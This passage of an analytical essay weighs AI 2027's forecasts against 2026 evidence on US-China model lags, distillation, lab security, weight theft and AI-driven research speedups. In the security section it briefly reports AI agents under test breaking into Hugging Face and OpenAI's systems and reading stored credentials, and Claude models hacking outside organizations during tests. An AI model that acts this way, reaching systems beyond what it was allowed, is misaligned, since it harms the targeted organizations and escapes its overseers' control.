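AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the real race was closer, "more like a 0-2 month lead between the top US AGI companies". The group didn't name the leader or explain how it arrived at the figure. One reader replied that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because each was ahead in different areas.

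Data from the research group Epoch AI give a rough measure of how long leads have lasted. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic first matched GPT-5 in late November 2025, about three and a half months after GPT-5 came out. By then Google had passed both companies with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 152, and the two-point difference is well within the margin of error.

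A top company can trail for more than two months, but the leader changes often, and none of these figures comes close to a nine-month lead. Veld's one-month gap is more realistic than the gap in AI 2027. If OpenBrain had rivals this close, a committee deciding whether to pause would have to worry about other American companies before it worried about DeepCent.

### A four-month lead that lasted eight days

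On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's index. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. Epoch had found in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead was worth more than four months of progress:

5 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 months = 4.3 months

On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Anthropic's lead on the index had lasted eight days at most.

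The 4.3-month figure is an estimate of how long it would take to close the gap in scores at the usual rate of progress. OpenAI closed it in eight days. The two figures differ because companies release new public models at intervals, and the score jumps each time, rather than rising a little every day. The November 9 comparison was between Anthropic's brand-new model and one that OpenAI was about to replace. OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so it must already have had most of the model's ability when Anthropic took the record.

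The timing of the two releases explains the difference between the figures much better than a speedup at OpenAI does, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't show that OpenAI was progressing 16 times as fast as usual.

The conversion into months also assumes a steady rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. At the older rate, five points would have equaled about eight months of progress. If the rate has doubled again since then, five points equal about two months. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for GPT-5.2 was 149 to 157, so a five-point lead can be partly noise.

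Two models that tie on an index can also differ in usefulness. In the same November article, Epoch's staff graded both models by hand on tasks from their own work, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored an average of 17 percentage points lower than Fable 5.2.

### American and Chinese developers

Epoch measures China's lag in calendar time. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4, which fits Aschenbrenner's remark about Yi-Large.

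Because Epoch repeats the calculation every day, the lag grows while the follower is between releases. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored about 145, a point and a half below OpenAI's o3, which was then three months old. No Chinese model did noticeably better in the next five months, so by the end of December the lag had passed eight months, more than double what it was on the day Qwen3 came out.

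In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the new Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. CAISI used a method from research on school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two, so CAISI can compare models that took different tests. V4 was about as able as GPT-5, which was eight months old. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

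The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and it shows how much a lag depends on the test:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds it about as capable overall as a GPT model from six months earlier.
- On hacking tasks alone, the same assessment puts it level with a Claude model from four months earlier.
- A programmer who writes as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from 3.4 months earlier.
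- Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between two versions of Claude Opus that were newer than any of these.

yaroslavvb adds that the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2 on the same index. A follower can therefore be only a few months behind in calendar time and still have a lot of ground to cover, if the leader has just made a large jump.

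Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next month. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed estimate of six to nine.

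K3 was much weaker at hacking. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models built attacks that took full control in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

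Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that the gap could widen again, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict Lambert's estimate from July.

### Closed and open-weight models

The gap between closed and open-weight models overlaps heavily with the gap between the United States and China. Epoch notes that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. A short lag matters more when the follower's weights are public, because anyone can then use a model that is only that far behind the leader's.

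In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of three months behind the state of the art. Its May 2026 update, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), found an average lag of four months since January, or eight points on the index.

These lags are hard to reconcile with the seven months that Epoch found for China. They differ partly because Epoch's average for China includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, and partly because the open-weight group includes American models, such as Meta's Llama. The rest of the difference may come from how each average treats the time between releases. The forum post *How far behind are open models?*, for example, counts only the time from when the first closed model passes a score to when the first open model does. By that count, DeepSeek's R1 was about 4.3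 months behind when it passed scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached in September 2024.

The lags measured in autumn 2026 are longer, but they cover narrower abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported a lag of six to seven months in hacking, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Since nobody has published the same overall measure for the autumn, we can't tell from these figures whether the gap has grown since May.

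UK AISI sees the gap narrowing over the longer term. The Decoder reports its estimate that open models were four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the narrowing has made a larger practical difference than such numbers suggest. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

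| Follower | Source | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other top American companies | AI Futures Project | February 2026 | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models | Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Chinese or open models, after Kimi K3 | Interconnects | July 2026 | Perhaps 3–5 months |
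| Open-weight models | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models | Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, hacking only | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AI 2027's guess that DeepCent lags by six months in 2026 fits these figures well. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead would be unusually long, because in Epoch's data Chinese models have taken a year or more to catch up only once, with GPT-4.

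### Why public comparisons can mislead

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but the scenarios are about the best models inside each company. Tech Jacks Solutions says in its summary of Epoch's May finding that closed labs keep some advanced models unpublished, and that the real lag may therefore be longer than four months.

The delay before a model's release can be long, so counting from release dates can understate a lead. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, and Epoch counts from the release. If the version OpenAI announced was already as good, the best Chinese models were about a year behind at the end of 2025, rather than eight months. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. CAISI later had access to it, and it scored 57 percent on the browser-attack test, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5,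 the best publicly available model in that comparison, and 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

Delays aren't always this long. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading post guessed that customers now get the best coding models only about a month after the company has them. The accuracy of the public lag also depends on the difference between the two sides' delays. If American and Chinese labs each hold their best models back for three months, the public lag is accurate. If the Chinese labs publish at once and the Americans wait, it is too short. Between American companies, the error could go in either direction. In November, for example, Anthropic's public lead was weak evidence of what OpenAI had ready.

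Developers can also choose or train for the tests on which they want to do well. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI put the gap at eight months, using tests that it had committed to before it saw any results, including two with tasks that the public can't see. K3 shows a similar pattern. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and even Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). American companies also pick flattering tests, and outsiders can't check CAISI's private one. But the six-month difference between the two estimates for V4 is a good reason to give little weight to developers' own comparisons.

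News reports often give the gap in percent, which makes it look even smaller. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent in October.

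A percentage-point gap in test scores can't be converted into months without knowing how hard the tests are. On three math competitions in CAISI's May evaluation, V4 was on average two percentage points behind GPT-5.5, because both models got nearly everything right. On a private programming test, it was 34 points behind. A study that relied mainly on easy tests would show the two countries almost level, and the measured gap would keep shrinking as both countries' scores approached 100 percent.

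### The dispute over distillation

Followers may also be close behind because they copy the leader. The measured lag is then accurate, but it is a poor guide to how well they would do without a leader to learn from.

American accusations of distillation go back to 2024. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers that year saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in early 2026, and the White House followed in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at stopping the practice.

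On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed accusation in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) in millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around regional bans, the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to anyone they suspect, so that the copied data is less useful.

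The advisory calls distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, but it gives evidence only of how much they took, not how much it helped. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion can only be a small part of the training data. Those tokens could still matter a great deal, because a small set of good examples late in training can teach a model a new way of working.

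Some of the advisory's details also look careless. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. These dates can't be right, because R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later updates of DeepSeek's models in mind.

The agencies say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so Moonshot had about six weeks. That is enough time to collect answers and use them in the last stage of training, but not to build a model of K3's size. If the agencies are right, Moonshot already had a strong model of its own and used Fable 5's answers to improve it.

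In November, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one case from 2024, university researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to Chinese teams because they can reuse an American model's answer to a hard question many times.

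The same report has the most direct testimony on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in the answer it gave. Nobody has published a measurement that could settle the question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which cover campaigns by seven Chinese labs, quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

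China's Ministry of Commerce said publicly in July that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It cited the very short time between American and Chinese releases and Chinese models' particular strength in fields such as front-end coding, and said that many American companies also distill Chinese models. In talks with American officials the same month, Reuters reported, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

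The ministry's point about short intervals is weaker than it looks, because a lab can collect answers from older American models for months before it finishes its own. Its point about front-end coding is better, because if K3 beats Fable 5 at something, Moonshot can't have got all of that ability by copying Fable 5.

K3's weakness at hacking, however, may support the accusations that it was distilled from American models, and The Decoder reads it that way. American companies block many hacking requests on their public models, so distilling those models would teach little about hacking. But a lab that did its own research and paid less attention to hacking would end up with the same weakness.

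Distillation has clearly happened on a large scale and probably helped, but no one has proven that it was the main cause. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that a developer who relies on it too much will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

### Catching up without the weights

In AI 2027, stealing Agent-2 takes DeepCent from six months behind to about level. In reality, followers have come within a few months of the leaders by means other than theft, and the public accusations against them are about copying models' answers, not their weights. Even perfect security for the weights would therefore not be enough to give the United States a long lead. With a lead this short, stealing a model that is already on sale would save a thief only a few months.

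The theft in AI 2027 is different because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so rivals can't distill it. They also couldn't distill the best models of a real lab that stopped selling them and used them only for its own research. The lab's public lead might still look like four or six months while its real lead grew, and stealing the weights would become the only quick way for rivals to match its models. Scenarios built around weight theft are therefore more convincing for a period of secret automated research than for the race so far.

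If American companies block most distillation, the next year or two should show how much the followers depended on it. The evidence would support the Chinese account if the lag stayed at four to eight months, and Washington's if it rose well past Ahmed's nine months. But if tighter chip controls took effect at the same time, it would be hard to tell which change had caused the longer lag.

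## What is known about lab security and stolen AI technology

Experts and past break-ins support the assumption that a determined state could steal a leading model's weights. But as of December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has done so. The known cases involve weaker attackers, most of whom took something other than weights.

### RAND's evidence that a state could take the weights

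AI 2027 takes its security levels from RAND's 2024 study, so its forecast depends partly on the 32 people RAND interviewed. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in information security. Another six handled information security for the government's national security agencies. Together, they should have known both the labs' defenses and what states can do, but readers can't check much of what they knew because it was secret.

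RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could get model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to breaking in with weapons. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully or if several of the experts supported including it. The experts then rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for criminals and other weaker attackers but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defense against those eight.

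The ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the ratings aren't probabilities of theft. A well-defended lab should do better, but a state can try many methods repeatedly and needs only one route that works. RAND gives the example of a lab with excellent security that has left a less secure copy of the weights somewhere else.

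RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". It thought standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A lab at level 5 would have eight independent layers of security, compared with two at level 3. It would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. It would supervise everyone who had access, and build its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. Some of these measures could take years to put in place.

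The experts disagreed widely about what it takes to stop a state from stealing model weights. Some thought RAND's level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that a lab can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, far fewer than the 1,000 or so that Dean assumed.

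The security experts also disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data, which protect Agent-3 in AI 2027. Some considered these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work. AI 2027 therefore relies mainly on a disputed measure to explain why only one theft occurs.

In RAND's later study of algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for secrets to get out. The people they consulted thought even amateurs could often succeed with methods that exploit employees. To stop the strongest attackers, a lab might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, possibly with the government's help. The study also notes that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic improvements behind a model, so a thief who takes them may get a few of the secrets too.

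### What intruders have taken

The known cases are easier to compare by what the intruder got. Credentials are data, such as passwords and access keys, that let someone into a system.

| Date | Company | Type | What got out or what the intruder reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Code and designs | Confidential files about its AI chips and software |
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights | The LLaMA model |
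| April 2023 | OpenAI | Secrets | Staff discussions about AI design |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights | A model close to GPT-4's level |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Code | Source code of Claude Code, its programming tool |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Credentials | Credentials from its code repositories |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Accounts and code | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, internal code |

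Weights leaked in two of these cases, and neither required a break-in. LLaMA leaked after Meta gave it to approved researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the permanent loss of one of the most capable models of its time. Companies now usually let customers query their best closed models without handing over the weights, which removes the risk of a customer leaking them.

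The Google case went furthest in court. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the engineer who had uploaded Google's files to his own account, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage means that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, even if the government didn't order it. The files he took would help someone build and run AI data centers.

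The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is the clearest known theft of algorithmic secrets. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. The employees' discussions aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how useful the stolen details were.

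Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, brought up the Anthropic leak in testimony to a congressional commission in April 2026. Lohn (2026) says in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese developers reading the code would have noticed a routine Anthropic used to poison models trained to copy its product. So a leak of ordinary product code can weaken a company's defenses against distillation.

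In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed an attack that compromised two employees' devices and exposed internal credentials, according to GlobalBR News' *OpenAI caught in TanStack npm supply chain chaos* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the attackers, in what seems to be the same incident, stole the credentials from OpenAI's code repositories. An attacker may be able to use stolen credentials to return for something more valuable if the company doesn't replace them in time.

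On July 25, 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) write that these accounts gave them access to the company's internal code and potentially to other services that employees had connected. To prove it, they submitted a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository. They say they avoided learning anything sensitive. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500.

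The team got from its first discovery to OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours, though it had been studying leading AI companies for a few months. If three researchers could do this, a state agency very probably could too. The break-in fits Dean's estimate that the leading lab's protection for secrets would be only a little above level 2 in 2026. That level isn't enough to stop a skilled team that has chosen its target.

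Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code is weaker evidence about the security of model weights, which a lab can keep behind further barriers. Hacktron stopped once it had proved that access, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much further an intruder could have gone.

The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that Hacktron's researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to help find the flaws. In April, Lohn had called the risk that AI would greatly strengthen Chinese hacking "more hypothetical than realized", but by August there was much more evidence of AI's hacking ability. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored credentials and other secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face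 breach* (2026).

### Why the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence

American officials have plenty of reasons to publicize Chinese theft, and they have made detailed accusations about ways of copying American AI other than stealing weights. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a warning about distillation (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). In his testimony, Lohn lists recruited experts, smuggled chips and distilled models among the things China has acquired. He says China may want to steal weights but cites no case of it doing so.

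This is weak evidence against the idea that China has already stolen a leading model. It would be stronger evidence if victims usually noticed such thefts and announced them.

State hackers often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, and they could only know of attacks that someone had detected.

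Two incidents from July 2026 suggest that companies can miss even intruders who aren't backed by a state. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organizations during tests, and two of the three hadn't noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Unnamed people told Reuters that someone had already notified the FBI by the time OpenAI learned that its own agents had been attacking Hugging Face for days (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*). A theft of weights should be easier to spot if the company is watching its outgoing traffic, because the thief has to move terabytes of data.

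A company that notices a breach may not disclose it. TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* reports that OpenAI's executives told employees about the 2023 intrusion but decided against announcing it because the hacker hadn't accessed information about customers or partners. The public learned of it from the press more than a year later. California and New York have since passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents, but Lohn considers the requirements generic. He suggests that the government's cybersecurity agency might be able to order AI companies to report breaches. Even then, the government could keep the reports secret to avoid showing China what it had detected.

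The lack of public reports should only slightly lower your estimate of the chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. For example, if you start at 50 percent and think such a theft had a one in five chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 44 percent. If you thought four in five thefts would become public, it should fall to about 17 percent. The one in five figure is more realistic, given what RAND's experts said about state attacks.

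The Chinese model Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, which is some indirect evidence that its developer, Moonshot, wasn't using the weights of a top American model. However, an intelligence agency that had stolen such a model would probably use it in secret, since it would have little reason to give it to a company that publishes its own weights.

### Why China may have more reason to steal now

China may also have made little effort to steal weights so far. Its companies can distill commercial American models or download good open-weight ones, so a theft would have gained them only a few months, and China might have lost its spies inside the lab.

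Lohn told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently" but were growing, for several reasons. The best models now give whoever has them an advantage in hacking. Anthropic's Mythos was unavailable to the public, so China couldn't test its abilities or learn from its answers. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. A hacker who stole such a list could use it immediately, without running the model.

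Companies may also withhold a model temporarily because they are worried about it. In August 2026, OpenAI was delaying the release of its Astra model while the company reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios. Rivals couldn't distill the model in the meantime.

The motive Lohn describes is to get a better hacking tool, while in AI 2027 China steals Agent-2 to catch up in AI research. A spy agency that wants a hacking tool needs far fewer chips than a lab that wants to automate research, and it doesn't have to believe in superintelligence. An attempt is therefore more likely than if China stole only to win a race to AGI, and the effect of a theft on that race is less certain.

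Lohn calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed" and warns against assuming that China wants what American companies want. He thinks the American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at almost any cost, while China wants as many people as possible to use its cheap models, which are good enough for many purposes. China blocks American AI services and, when he testified, hadn't bought any of the advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. It may worry about depending on technology that the United States could cut off or that might contain hidden triggers.

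How much security a lab needs depends on how high a priority its model is for attackers. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If American models are one target among many, security level 4 should stop most attempts. If China's leaders come to see a withheld model as the key to military or economic power, its developer will need level 5.

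### Whether the labs can keep a state out

Labs don't publish much about their defenses, partly because the details would help attackers, and they don't claim to be safe from states. In May 2025, Anthropic said its new security standard was meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not state operations that specifically target the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that after the attack, OpenAI said it had tightened the security of its test environment and that this would slow its research while it fixed the flaws. Aschenbrenner had expected security to slow labs down somewhat, but OpenAI hasn't said how much speed it is losing.

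Outside assessments are harsher. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that labs have serious gaps in computer and physical security that a competent adversary could easily exploit. It also considers insiders a big problem, because China is known to pressure people through family or financial ties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice at leading AI companies doesn't reach level 5. The institute runs a task force to get labs to that level, so it has some interest in stressing the gap, but RAND had reached the same conclusion before the task force existed.

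The people working on level 5 think it is attainable with enough preparation. *Security* (2025), a talk by one of the task force's leaders, describes a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of level 5 within three years, by about May 2028. In May 2026 the group published the first revision of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It defines level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority state operation, so even reaching level 5 would not guarantee protection. The standard starts with what labs must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. A lab that begins only after an alarming theft will find these hard to speed up.

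Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has proposed a national program to reach level 5, but he acknowledges a major obstacle. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, he says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Cryptographers spent decades learning how to let a system use a secret key millions of times without revealing it, but AI developers have no comparable protection for a model that answers millions of questions.

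The same article raises staffing problems. By some measures, almost half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might not pass a government background check. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought engineers told to live somewhere remote would leave for a startup. Nevo replies that level 5's strictest rules would apply only to small groups, because most of a lab's work doesn't involve reading the full weights directly.

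His answer works better for weights than for algorithmic secrets, which researchers need to know to do their jobs. A lab could therefore protect its best model from China and still lose the methods used to build it.

Timing may be the biggest problem. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, AI will automate AI research before labs reach level 5. AI 2027 has the same order of events, so for most of 2027 OpenBrain has models that are extremely valuable to a rival and can't reliably protect them from a state.

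A lab can reduce the risk of theft by using its best model only for its own research. That gives China more reason to steal the model, but it also lets the lab keep the weights off the internet, which it can't do with a model that serves customers. Isolating the weights would be less convenient and would slow the lab's research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself but doesn't isolate it from the internet.

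## What a stolen model would add to a rival's research

In these scenarios, stolen weights matter mainly because they would speed up the thief's own AI research. AI 2027 estimates that China could make its research nearly 50 percent faster by stealing Agent-1 in early 2026. Measurements from late 2026 suggest that the best American models now speed up their developers' work by more than that. A thief would probably gain less than the developer does, because it would have fewer chips and already uses AI of its own.

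### How much AI speeds up the leading labs

Staff from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

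The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on more complex work may be different, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

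METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would be five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario from the same group, and the result surprised them. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that a company would have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers before 2029. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

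The 1.7 figure covers all progress, not just algorithms. AI 2027 splits progress evenly between algorithms and compute, so 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4. In the story, the latest Agent-1 has a multiplier of 2 and Agent-2 has 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic's best models would fall between them. By this rough method, Anthropic is about three months ahead of the story rather than five. The difference hardly matters, because METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would put the multiplier between about 1.5 and 4.

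Anthropic may also have been slow to recognize how useful its models had become. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lab that doesn't recognize this in time may also be late to protect the weights.

### Why task success and code share don't measure speed

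OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

- For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March.
- For tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35 percent of the time, up from 13 percent.
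- They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs.
- They succeeded 25 percent of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model.

You can't calculate from these rates how much agents speed up research. An agent that completes 46 percent of its tasks may save much less than 46 percent of the work, because someone has to check the results and redo the failures. It could also save more, if researchers run many agents at once on ideas they would otherwise have skipped. People also chose which tasks to give an agent, so the rates may be higher than they would be for research as a whole.

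Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, with people supervising, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate AI's contributions. It also doesn't show how much longer the same work would have taken without Claude.

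Test results can be an even poorer guide to actual research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI had to reproduce research results. Scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, yet in February 2026 Claude led almost none of the company's research.

The share of code that AI writes is a weak guide too, because coding is only part of the job. If coding takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, AI writes all the code but the researcher works only 1.7 times as fast.

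Even a real gain in staff productivity produces a smaller gain in progress. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, takes this to mean that the model was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, which he considers very unlikely. He had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate is well above that range.

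### How much of the speedup a thief would get

To estimate the thief's gain, you need to separate labor from compute. Labor here means the thinking and coding that people or AI models do, and R&D compute means the chips that run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's:

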